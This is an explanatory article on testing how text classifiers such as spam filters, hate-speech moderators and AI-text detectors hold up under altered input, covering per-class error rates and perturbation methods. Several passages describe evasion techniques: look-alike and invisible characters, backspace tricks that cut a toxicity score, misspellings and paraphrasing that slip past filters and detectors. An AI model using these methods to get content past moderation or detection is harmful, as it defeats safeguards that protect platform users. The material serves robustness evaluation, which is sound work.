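# Input perturbation in the robustness evaluation of text classifiers, and its effect on the error rate of each class

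## Text classifiers, their two kinds of error, and what a robustness test measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Mail services use them to keep spam out of inboxes, social platforms use them to find abusive posts, and schools and publishers use them to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a document. The text that reaches a classifier is often messier than the text its developers tested it on. People make typing errors, grammar checkers rewrite sentences, and some senders change their wording on purpose to get past the filter. A robustness evaluation measures how often the classifier errs when its inputs change in these ways.

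A classifier with two labels can make two kinds of error. A detector of AI-written text, for example, can label a student's own essay as AI-written or a model's essay as human-written. These errors harm different people, and their rates can differ widely. Altering the input can raise one rate close to 100% while barely changing the other, so the definitions below treat the classes separately.

### From text to label

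Most classifiers work in two steps. First, a model computes a score s(x) for the text x. The score rises with the model's confidence that x belongs to the positive class, which is the class of interest, such as abuse, spam or AI-written text. Everything else is the negative class. A threshold t then turns the score into a label: f(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's moderation service for developers gives each text a score between 0 and 1 in categories such as harassment, hate and violence, and a true-or-false flag. A customer can act on the flag or apply its own thresholds to the scores. Spam filters have the same structure. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes one built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and a public collection of 5,574 text messages labeled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate). The filter's score is the probability of spam, which the experimenters recorded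 again after each of several fixed alterations to a message.

Detectors of AI-written text get their scores in more varied ways. Of the nine that Shill and Nandi (2026) tested in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, two were trained on labelled examples. The other seven computed a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words, because machine-written text tends to contain more high-probability words.

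A text's true class can be a fact that someone can record, such as an essay's origin, or a judgement that depends on the reader, such as whether a tweet is hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers independently judge each of 540,000 tweets, and found only moderate agreement at the boundary between hate and non-hate.

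### The error rate of each class

Let X be a random text and Y its true class. The class-conditional distribution P_y is the distribution of texts whose true class is y. For a spam filter, P_1 describes how likely each possible message is among spam messages, and P_0 does the same for legitimate ones. The class-conditional risk is the probability that the classifier errs on a text from P_y:

R_y = P(f(X) ≠ y | Y = y)

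With two classes, R_0 is the false positive rate, the share of negative texts that the classifier flags. R_1 is the false negative rate, the share of positive texts that it fails to flag. Statisticians often call these the type I and type II error rates, and 1 − R_1 is called the true positive rate or recall. Real systems sometimes return a verdict that fits neither class, so evaluators need a convention for counting it. For example, two of the three detectors that Epoch AI measured can return "Mixed", and Epoch counts that verdict on a wholly AI-written passage as a failure to detect.

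The overall risk is the probability of any error, P(f(X) ≠ Y). Splitting it by true class gives the formula that Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, take as their starting point:

R = P(Y = 0) · R_0 + P(Y = 1) · R_1

The overall risk weights each class's error rate by how common the class is, and with more than two classes the sum has more terms. A classifier can therefore fail on a rare class with little effect on the overall risk. Tonneau and colleagues drew their tweets to represent a full day on Twitter, and on average across languages 0.29% were hateful. On such a stream, a filter that never flags anything would have R_0 = 0 and R_1 = 1, and it would still be right 99.71% of the time. If a change of spelling raised the share of hateful tweets that a working filter misses from 10% to 60%, the overall risk would rise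 by 0.0029 × 0.5, or about 0.15 percentage points. A random sample of a thousand tweets would contain about three hateful ones, far too few to show the change.

Many benchmarks avoid this by including equal numbers of both classes, but a single accuracy figure still does not show which class the errors fall in. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran language models as content moderators on seven balanced benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Models can also rank differently by balanced accuracy than they would in use. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% of Hu's items and OLMo on 68%. If only 5% of content were harmful, the same error rates would make Gemma wrong on about 26% of items and OLMo on about 12%, even though OLMo would miss more than half of the harmful content.

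The class weights also affect training, since most methods minimize overall risk. Xia and colleagues calculated what happens when censors delete part of one class, which leaves P_y unchanged but makes the class rarer. In their mathematical example, two classes start out equally common, and the classifier with the lowest overall risk errs on 8% of the censored class before any deletion, 12% after half of the class is deleted, and 36% after 95% is deleted. They also tested five standard methods on posts about strikes from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censorship falls mainly on reports of real strikes. The methods mislabelled between 67% and 100% of those reports. Versions of the methods with a 20% cap on that error mislabelled between 15% and 20%.

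The problem remains when a classifier is allowed to abstain. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that the error rate over all definite decisions can be low even when the rate is high for a class that receives few of them.

### Thresholds and rankings

Raising the threshold flags fewer texts, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same and the false negative rate rises or stays the same. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", such as flagging at most 0.5% of human writing. The cap fixes the threshold, and the institution then checks whether the resulting false negative rate is acceptable. Chicago Booth, reporting on their comparison of three commercial detectors, gives false positive rates below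 1% for all three, but false negative rates that range from roughly 0–2% for GPTZero to 10–40% for Originality.ai, depending on which model wrote the text.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. It does not depend on a threshold. If a filter gives two spam messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate messages scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spam message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the same filter flags one of the three legitimate messages and misses one of the two spam messages. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5.

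Because AUROC compares one positive text with one negative text, it takes no account of how common the classes are. This makes it a poor guide to what a user of the classifier will see. The share of flagged texts that are truly positive, known as precision, depends heavily on the prevalence p of the positive class. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation, which in the present notation reads:

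precision = p(1 − R_1) / [p(1 − R_1) + (1 − p)R_0]

With p = 0.29%, a filter that catches 90% of hateful tweets and flags only 1% of the others has a precision of about 21%, so roughly four in five of its flags are wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. The classifiers ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

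### What a robustness test adds

A robustness test alters the texts but keeps the classifier and the labels the same. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as accuracy on the altered test texts minus accuracy on the originals, for a model trained only on unaltered texts. The difference is usually negative. For example, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), replacing words in film reviews with common misspellings lowered the accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, from 92.2% to 62.0%.

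A difference in accuracy has the same weakness as overall risk, and changes in the two classes' error rates can also cancel out. Suppose that a balanced test gives a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 25%, and that an alteration swaps the two figures. Accuracy is 85% before and after, so robustness in Zhang and colleagues' sense is zero, although the classifier now flags five times as many innocent writers. The class-by-class version of the measure is R_y′ − R_y, where R_y and R_y′ are the error rates on class y before and after the alteration. A perturbation kernel, a table of probabilities for each altered text, can describe the alteration's effect.

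A robustness test has to keep the same threshold when the input is perturbed. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) contrasts this with the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each test set, which needs labelled examples that an operator will not have when the incoming text changes. Shill and Nandi set each threshold so that a detector would flag 1% of clean human documents, and confirmed that it flagged about 1.1% of held-out ones. They then inserted invisible zero-width characters into human text. At the unchanged threshold, a detector based on average word probability flagged 98% of the human documents. Choosing a new threshold to bring the rate back to 1% would have hidden this failure.

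AUROC can mislead here too. When Shill and Nandi had a paraphrasing model rewrite the machine-written texts, the AUROC of the detector Binoculars against clean human text rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its true positive rate at the threshold for 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. The paraphraser had made the scores of machine-written texts more uniform. Low scores rose above those of many human texts, which raised the AUROC, while some high scores fell below the strict threshold, which lowered the true positive rate.

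Keeping the same classifier is hard when a company runs it remotely, because the company can change or withdraw it. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective, whose scores gave Tonneau and colleagues their best trained classifier, will go out of service after 31 December 2026.

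Alterations differ in whether anyone intends them and in how the tester picks them. Moradi and Samwald simulated accidental noise, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and distinguished it from adversarial changes, which they regard as worst cases that seldom arise in ordinary use. But a deliberate change is not always a worst case. A spammer who puts a space inside every suspicious word follows a fixed habit and may know nothing about the filter. Testers estimate the average-case risk by drawing alterations at random from a stated distribution, and the worst-case risk by searching the permitted alterations for any that causes an error. For the same permitted set, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the average-case risk.

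### Measuring the size of a change to a text

"Permitted" implies a limit on how far a text may change. Such a limit is easy to define for images, because an image of fixed size is a list of numbers. An altered image can be written as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change. The tester bounds the size of δ with an ℓp norm, such as the square root of the sum of squared changes (p = 2) or the largest change to any pixel (p = ∞). If δ is small enough, the altered image looks the same as the original.

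Small amounts of numerical noise cannot be added directly to text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the byte sequence 78, 74, 2D, 00. Adding −0.09, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.1 to its elements produces something that is no longer a sequence of bytes, just as there is no letter a tenth of the way from a to b. Addition also requires sequences of the same length, so it cannot represent a dropped letter, which shortens the text. Language models turn words into lists of numbers internally, and some methods add noise to those numbers. But *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the robustness guarantees these methods give typically do not cover even a few edits to the text itself.

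The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ. It suits the discrete nature of text, but it can overstate the size of an edit that shifts letters. For example, "free prize" and "fre prizes" both have ten characters, counting the space, and differ at seven positions, although deleting an e and adding an s turns the first into the second.

Those two operations give an edit distance of 2. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A single edit would not be enough here. It would have to be a substitution, because the texts have equal length, and a substitution corrects only one of the seven positions. This version, which counts each of the three operations as one, is also known as Levenshtein distance. If a tester restricts the operations, the distance may depend on direction. For example, if only deletions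 are allowed, "free" can become "fre" in one step, but "fre" cannot become "free".

An edit limit also means little unless the tester names the unit, since replacing "free" with "complimentary" is one edit in words and at least nine in characters. The number of texts within the limit grows very fast as the limit rises. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, a text of 100 characters has 2,600 variants at exactly one substitution and more than 3.3 million at exactly two. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so testers have to sample or search.

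## How test texts are altered: characters, words, sentences and search

A perturbation mechanism is a rule that takes a text and produces an altered one. Some mechanisms always give the same output for the same input. Others are random and will usually give different outputs if run twice on the same text. Most have a strength parameter, such as the share of characters to delete. An error rate under "typing errors" means little without these details, since the phrase could cover one swapped pair of letters or the loss of every second character.

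### Characters

Random deletion is the simplest mechanism to define. *IndicDetect* (2026), a study of detectors for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, deletes each character of a text independently with probability p and keeps the rest in order. With p = 0.05, "free" stays intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It becomes "fre" if exactly one e is deleted, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 8.6%. The study sets p = 0.5 and presents the result as an imitation of natural typing errors. At that rate, a six-letter word survives intact only once in 64 times, which is far worse than careless typing.

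Substitution replaces one character with another, insertion adds a character, and a swap exchanges two adjacent characters, which usually counts as two edits in Levenshtein distance. For substitution and insertion, the tester must also decide where the new characters come from. Moradi and Samwald substituted characters from neighbouring keys on the keyboard and inserted random ones. Each of their methods alters a randomly chosen word. They delete characters only from words of at least three characters and never remove the first or last, which keeps most words recognisable.

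*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) imitates machine errors by simulating faulty scanning of biomedical abstracts. Substitutions have a weight of 0.50, and deletions and insertions have weights of 0.25 each. A piece of text of length |t| has an error probability of 0.15/√|t|, which is 7.5% at length 4 and 5% at length 9.

Testers set the strength of a perturbation as either a rate or a count. A rate of 5% changes about 5 characters in a text of 100 and about 50 in a text of 1,000. A fixed count changes the same number in both, so it alters a larger share of the shorter text. Moradi and Samwald used a count, capping alterations at one to four per text. Averaged over their character mechanisms, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell by 17.4 percentage points with one alteration and by 21.3 points with four, so most of the drop came from the first alteration.

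Some alterations change the stored text but not its appearance. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts, gives different numbers to the Latin a and the Cyrillic а, which look the same. A program therefore treats them as different characters, and a word with the wrong one may match nothing in the classifier's vocabulary. A random look-alike mechanism replaces a randomly chosen share of the characters with visually similar ones. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that such replacements substantially lowered the performance of language models but had little or no effect on human readers. Replacing more characters does not always do more harm. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that raising the share from 20% to 30% made the attack no more effective against one detector of AI-written text.

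*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) combined look-alikes with three other changes: invisible characters, control characters that make a screen show text in a different order from the stored one, and extra letters followed by a backspace, so that the letters are stored but not shown. Adding a few letters hidden by backspaces lowered a classifier's toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

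Edit distance is a poor measure of how visible such changes are. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so it is 1,000 edits away from the title a reader sees. Software can undo many of these changes by stripping invisible characters and mapping look-alikes to one standard letter. But it can't remove or replace every such character, because some languages need them. Persian, for example, uses an invisible character in ordinary spelling.

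An inserted space splits a word into pieces that the classifier may not recognise. TextBugger, an attack program that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) surveys, can insert a space between two characters of a word. In the spam experiment in *Evasion Attacks*, the experimenters first misspelled words, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then added stray spaces, and finally appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." They kept each alteration when they added the next, so the last score measures the combined effect of all three, not the effect of the phrase alone.

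### Words

Word deletion removes each word with a set probability, or removes a set number of words at random. Moradi and Samwald also repeated a word, shuffled a few consecutive words, changed verb tenses, and added or removed "not", which can change the correct label. When BERT classified questions by the type of answer they require, its score fell from 90.4% to 89.3% with a repeated word, but to 74.5% with shuffled words. The score of XLNet, which is trained to predict words in varying orders, fell only from 92.0% to 83.1% under the same shuffling.

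Synonym substitution needs a list of permitted replacements. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) built theirs from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They first adjusted the vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, since words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. The synonym set of a word x contains x and every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of x, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

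For random draws they used a larger perturbation set, P_x. It contains up to K words that a chain of synonyms connects to x, with K = 100 by default, and takes those most similar to x first. The mechanism replaces each word of a text X = x_1, …, x_L, independently of the others, with a word drawn uniformly from its set. The probability of obtaining the text Z = z_1, …, z_L is therefore:

Π_X(Z) = 1 / (|P_{x_1}| · |P_{x_2}| · … · |P_{x_L}|)

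if every z_i belongs to P_{x_i}, and zero otherwise. Suppose that a text has three words, whose sets contain 4, 1 and 5 words. There are 20 possible outputs, each with probability 1/20, and one of them is the original text. On average the mechanism changes 3/4 + 0 + 4/5 = 1.55 words.

This mechanism has no setting for the share of words replaced. A word with 100 entries in its set changes 99% of the time, so a typical output changes most of the words that have many neighbours. The strength parameter is K, because a larger set admits less similar words. To prove robustness, Ye, Gong and Liu had a classifier vote over many such draws. Its accuracy on unaltered film reviews was 88.5% with K = 20 but 67.5% with K = 1,000. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a gentler variant, which masks only some of the words at random and replaces those with similar ones.

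Removing stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", involves no randomness. Many systems do it to clean text before classifying it, and errors arise when the training texts and the incoming texts are not cleaned the same way. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, trained BERT on raw questions in six categories. The model classified 96.88% of raw test questions correctly, but only 48.80% after cleaning that included removing stop words. Cleaning that removed punctuation and capitals but kept stop words lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

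How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the task. On BBC news articles, the full cleaning lowered BERT's accuracy only from 98.16% to 92.94%. A cleaned article still has many words that reveal its topic, whereas the cleaning cut the question set from 3,309 tokens (words or other units) to 1,493. Standard stop-word lists also tend to include "who", "where" and "when", which help to distinguish questions about people, places and dates.

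Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, use a single mechanism to alter both characters and words. It corrupts each token with probability α · p_max, where α runs from 0 to 1 and p_max is the highest rate allowed. For each token selected, it draws an operation, such as dropping the word, swapping adjacent characters or hitting a neighbouring key. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 labelled examples and repeated the test five times at each noise level. On all four text datasets, its accuracy fell significantly as α rose. It fell least on film reviews with two labels and most on Yelp reviews with five. They suggest that this is partly because random guessing would still be right half of the time with two labels but only a fifth of the time with five.

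### Six mechanisms on the same tweets

In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusager and Saquer (2026) altered a sample of 3,000 tweets using six mechanisms, each at three rates. Their baseline classifier was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, which sorted hateful tweets by whether they concerned age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The score on the unaltered tweets was 97.49%.

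| Mechanism | Rates | F1 at the lowest rate | F1 at the middle rate | F1 at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character deletion | 5, 10, 15% | 92.56% | 85.45% | 76.17% |
| Character substitution | 5, 10, 15% | 92.25% | 86.25% | 79.02% |
| Character insertion | 5, 10, 15% | 93.37% | 87.93% | 81.20% |
| Word deletion | 10, 20, 30% | 94.22% | 91.29% | 87.10% |
| Abbreviations | 10, 20, 30% | 97.08% | 96.84% | 96.84% |
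| Slang | 10, 20, 30% | 97.52% | 97.52% | 97.52% |

Deleting 15% of the characters did more harm than deleting 30% of the words, partly because it damaged more words. If each character is deleted independently, a five-letter word has a 0.85⁵, or about 44%, chance of staying intact, so more than half of such words lose at least one letter.

The slang score is identical at all three rates, and accuracy differs from the unaltered result by 0.03 percentage points, or one tweet in 3,000. Abusager and Saquer interpret these figures as resilience, but it is more likely that the mechanism could replace few words, so raising the nominal rate changed little. Testers can rule this out by reporting how many texts changed and by how much.

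RoBERTa's clean score in the noise test was higher than its F1 of 95.04% in cross-validation, where a model never sees the test tweets during training. This may mean that some of the 3,000 tweets came from the training data, which would make the classifier look better than it would on new tweets.

The dataset has no "not hateful" class, so an error here means confusing one kind of hate with another. These results therefore don't measure how many hateful tweets a platform's filter would miss. The averages may also hide differences between the categories. In the full dataset, tweets about religion average 198 characters and those in the "other" category about 86, so a 15% deletion rate removes about 30 characters from the first and 13 from the second.

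### Sentences

Back-translation uses a program to translate a text into another language and back. In paraphrasing, a language model restates the text in other words. Both methods can change word order, sentence length and vocabulary at once, which makes edit distance a weak measure of how much they alter the text.

It is also hard to calculate how likely they are to produce a given output. For back-translation, the probability of obtaining x' from x is a sum over every possible intermediate translation z:

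P(x' | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(x' | z)

There are far too many possible translations to sum over. A language model that paraphrases directly picks one token at a time, so the probability of a paraphrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A tester who runs the model can compute that product, but cannot list all the paraphrases that would make a classifier err. In practice, the tester can sample paraphrases and count the errors.

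Rewriting with a language model has no natural strength parameter. A tester can ask for a light or thorough rewrite, raise the model's temperature (a setting that makes less probable words more likely) or repeat the process several times, but none of these fixes the amount of change in advance. To make a test repeatable, testers need to save the altered texts as well as the instructions, because the company behind the model may update it.

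Small changes to the wording can cause more errors than large ones. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) found that the classifiers they tested were robust to paraphrases by GPT-3.5, although attacks on single words and characters often succeeded. A news story about football is still recognisable as sport after it has been reworded. Paraphrasing is more likely to cause errors when the label depends on the wording itself, as it does for detectors of AI-written text.

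### Searching for an alteration that causes an error

The methods described so far can run without any access to the classifier. A search-based attack queries the classifier and keeps the alterations that move its output toward a wrong answer. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines the aim as finding an altered text x̃ that the classifier f labels differently from the original x, so that f(x̃) ≠ f(x), within certain constraints. Some constraints limit the individual changes, for example to synonyms, and others limit the distance between the original and the finished text. The toolkit TextAttack similarly builds attacks from a goal, a set of permitted transformations and a search method.

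Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe a search that runs as follows:

1. List the positions in the text where a word may change, and the candidate replacements for each.
2. Try replacements at the unused positions, and choose the position where one of them most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
3. Apply every candidate at that position to each text kept so far, and keep only the K texts with the lowest confidence in the correct label for the next round.
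4. Stop when a text within the budget gets a wrong label, or when no positions remain.

Keeping only K texts makes the search fast enough to use, but it may discard a text that would have led to an error later. A failed search therefore does not prove that the classifier is safe.

Altering texts at random can give a very different impression of a classifier's robustness than searching for alterations of the same kind that cause errors. Yang and colleagues report that attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews succeeded more than 89.7% of the time, replacing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90.66% of the sets of altered texts examined, a random substitution left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9. Most reviews had alterations that caused errors, but these were a small share of the possible alterations.

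Because the search uses the classifier's outputs to choose changes, the distribution of altered texts depends on the classifier under test, even when the attack program is the same. The search also treats the classes differently, even if it uses the same list of synonyms for both. It looks for changes that lower the spam score of a spam message and changes that raise the spam score of a legitimate one.

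Reusing the results of earlier attacks makes classifiers easier to compare, because testers can run them all on the same texts. Sourati and colleagues attacked three models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, until each had made 800 errors per attack method, and kept the cases in which all three failed. For one attack on a set of encyclopedia articles, this left 347 original texts, each with three altered versions. Because such a collection contains only cases in which those three models failed, it may miss the weaknesses of a newer model.

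An alteration that fools a classifier can stop working over time. In an early attack on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. By 2022 the same altered comment scored 0.88.

### Changing a single word

If an attacker may replace only one word, there are few enough possible changes to test them all. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) did this for BERT classifiers in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. The search took 197 hours on a graphics processor for a classifier of news topics and 115 hours for one of film reviews. They summarized the results in two measures, κ (kappa) for each word and ρ (rho) for the whole classifier.

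Let D⁺ be the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and let V be the classifier's vocabulary. For a text x and a word w, let S(x, w) be the set of texts made by replacing one word of x with w. Then κ(w) is the share of texts x in D⁺ for which the classifier mislabels at least one text in S(x, w). The measure ρ is the share of pairs (x, w), with x in D⁺ and w in V, for which the classifier mislabels no text in S(x, w). If ρ = 1, replacing any one word of a text in D⁺ with any word in V never causes an error.

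The two are linked by a simple formula:

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) · Σ_w κ(w)

A table with a row for each text and a column for each word shows why. A cell contains 1 if the word can cause an error somewhere in the text, and 0 otherwise. Each κ(w) is the average of one column, and ρ is one minus the average of the whole table. For example, if there are four texts, and three words can cause errors in two, one and none of them respectively, the values of κ are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Their average is 0.25, so ρ is 0.75.

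ρ was 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on film reviews. These high values offer limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one word that works. In the news classifier, 95% of vocabulary words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and the strongest 0.1% could flip as many as 38.7%. For film reviews, the corresponding figures were 12.4% and 49.4%.

A full search is too slow for routine use, so Xu and colleagues also estimate the effect of each replacement. They mask one position in the text and compute the gradient, which indicates how the classifier's confidence would change if the vector at that position moved slightly. They use the gradient to predict the effect of putting each vocabulary word in that position, without running the classifier each time. They then check the most promising replacements on the classifier and stop after a set number of consecutive failures. Any successful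 replacement they miss makes κ too low and ρ too high.

Their attack uses the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. In a text of 40 words this gives 2,000 candidates, one for each word in each position. The program tests candidates until it finds 50 that change the answer or runs out. It then picks the one that best combines similarity to the original with fluency, and the experimenters count a success only if the similarity exceeds 0.8. The attack succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, although human raters judged that the original label no longer fit some of the altered texts.

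κ and ρ are not broken down by class. Xu and colleagues found that inserting the word "online" repeatedly made the classifier mistake business news for technology news. There is no reason to expect the same word to make it mistake technology news for business news. Computing κ and ρ separately for the texts of each class would show which class's texts a word causes the classifier to mislabel, and would require no further queries once the table is complete.

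### Spellings collected from real users

Generated noise reflects its designer's idea of how people write. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings from social media, criticizes researchers for deriving the usual character tricks from known weaknesses of classifiers, not from observation. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 spellings that people had used online. Attacks with these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa. Human judges rated them better than TextBugger's alterations at preserving meaning and passing for human writing.

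Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, used this collection to build a test set of toxic comments. They removed each word of a comment in turn to find the one with the most effect on a BERT classifier's score. They then replaced that word with a spelling from the collection, such as "stuppppid" or "st*pid", favouring the rarer types of alteration to make the set more varied. Of the 2,120 results, 1,339 remained after review by crowd workers. The spellings are therefore real, but their positions and frequencies are not, because the method replaced one word per comment, selected using BERT, whereas people choose which words to disguise themselves and may disguise several or none.

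At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective recognised 81.4% of the original comments as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones. All the comments were toxic, so its false negative rate rose from 18.6% to 32.8%, and the test could not measure its false positive rate. A filter that flagged every comment with odd spellings would do very well on this test, but it would also flag harmless comments such as "sooooo happy".

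Ye, Le and Lee also tried to restore the original words with four spelling correctors. The best, Google's, recovered 75.5% of them, and the worst recovered 58.3%. Changes in capitalization were easy to undo. Google's corrector recovered only 32.2% of the words with special characters, while a simple dictionary program recovered 80.9%. But restoring the original spelling can remove part of the meaning, as when "democRATs" becomes "democrats" and the insult is lost.

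### The mechanisms side by side

In the table below, a mechanism is reversible to the extent that software could recover the original from the altered text alone.

| Mechanism | Unit changed | Reversible? | Depends on the classifier under test? | Strength parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap | Character | Partly, by spelling correction | No | Rate per character, or number per text |
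| Look-alike characters | Character | Mostly, by mapping to standard letters | No, if drawn at random | Share of characters replaced |
| Invisible and control characters | Stored code, not visible text | Mostly, by stripping | No, if drawn at random | Number inserted |
| Extra spaces | Character | Mostly, by rejoining words | No | Number or rate of insertions |
| Word deletion | Word | No | No | Share or number of words |
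| Synonym substitution | Word | No | No, if drawn at random | Size of the set, share of words replaced |
| Removal of stop words or punctuation | Word or punctuation mark | No | No | Choice of list |
| Back-translation | Sentence or whole text | No | No | Intermediate language, number of rounds |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Sentence or whole text | No | No | Instructions, temperature, number of rounds |
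| Spellings collected from users | Word | Partly, by spelling correction | No, unless it chooses the words to alter | Number of words altered |
| Search-based attack | Any of the above | As for the changes it uses | Yes | Edit budget, candidate list, number of queries |

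## How a perturbation changes the distribution of each class

An error rate describes a whole class of texts, so to work out how typing errors affect it, a tester needs to know how common each original text is in the class and how likely the perturbation mechanism is to turn it into each possible altered text. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) describes the alterations with Markov kernels, one for each class. A Markov kernel is a rule that gives every input a probability distribution over outputs.

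### A mechanism as a kernel

Let K_y(x'|x) be the probability that a mechanism turns the text x, from class y, into the text x'. One possible output is x itself, unchanged. For each x, the probabilities of all the outputs add up to one:

Σ_x' K_y(x'|x) = 1

In this notation, the earlier example of random deletion at 5% gives K(free|free) ≈ 0.815 and K(fre|free) ≈ 0.086. The remaining probability, about 0.1, is split among other strings, such as "fee" and "ree". A deterministic mechanism, such as removing stop words, gives one output a probability of 1 and every other output 0.

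If there are finitely many possible texts, a kernel is simply a matrix, as Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, point out. Running one mechanism after another then amounts to multiplying their matrices. If K runs first and L runs on its output, the combined kernel is:

M(x''|x) = Σ_x' K(x'|x) · L(x''|x')

The spam experiment that misspelled words and then added stray spaces therefore used a single combined kernel. The order of the perturbations can matter. For example, a spelling corrector removes many typing errors if it runs after they are introduced, but none if it runs before.

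The probability of each perturbation can differ from one text to the next. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives every input its own distribution of perturbations because noise can depend on the input, as when a temperature sensor is noisier at high temperatures than at low ones. For categorical inputs, it suggests a symmetric matrix of probabilities, in which a change from a to b is as likely as a change from b to a. This symmetry rarely suits text, because many alterations, such as deletions, work in only one direction.

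The subscript y allows the alteration to depend on the class as well as on the text. A kernel is class-blind if the alteration depends only on the text, so that two identical texts have the same chance of each alteration whatever their true classes. A program that simulates typing errors is class-blind, but a spammer who disguises words only in spam is not. A search-based attack is not class-blind either, because it searches for a different error in each class. Iacovissi and colleagues make the same distinction between attribute noise, which depends only on the input, and adversarial noise, which depends on the input and the label.

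A class-blind kernel can still alter one class more than the other. For example, a rule that misspells only swear words is class-blind if it treats them the same way in friendly and abusive texts, but it will mostly change abusive texts.

A kernel must return some text for every input, so it cannot directly describe a platform that deletes posts. Iacovissi and colleagues show this limitation for selection bias, where some examples are more likely than others to reach the dataset. Reweighting the examples gives the right distribution, but the weights for a given input do not add up to one, as they must in a kernel.

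### From clean texts to altered ones

Suppose that a tester draws a text x from P_y and then an altered text x' from K_y(x'|x). The probability of drawing this pair is P_y(x) · K_y(x'|x). Adding up every original that could have produced x' gives the perturbed class-conditional distribution:

P̃_y(x') = Σ_x P_y(x) · K_y(x'|x)

Suppose 70% of the texts in an artificially small class are "free" and 30% are "fre". After random deletion at 5% per character, the share of "fre" is 0.7 × 0.086 + 0.3 × 0.857, or about 32%. The first product is the share of texts that were "free" and lost only an e, and the second is the share that were already "fre" and stayed intact. The share of "free" falls to 57%, and the other 11% of the texts become strings that the class did not originally contain.

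The perturbed risk is the classifier's error rate on this new distribution. Let 1[f(x') ≠ y] equal 1 if the classifier gets x' wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

R̃_y = P̃_y(f(x') ≠ y) = Σ_x' P̃_y(x') · 1[f(x') ≠ y]

Substituting the formula for P̃_y and adding over x' first gives the same quantity in another form:

R̃_y = Σ_x P_y(x) · r_y(x), where r_y(x) = Σ_x' K_y(x'|x) · 1[f(x') ≠ y]

Here r_y(x) is the failure probability of the text x, the chance that the classifier errs on a random alteration of it. The error rate on the altered class is therefore the average failure probability of the clean texts. Iacovissi and colleagues prove a general version of this equality for any bounded loss function and note that it holds for every classifier.

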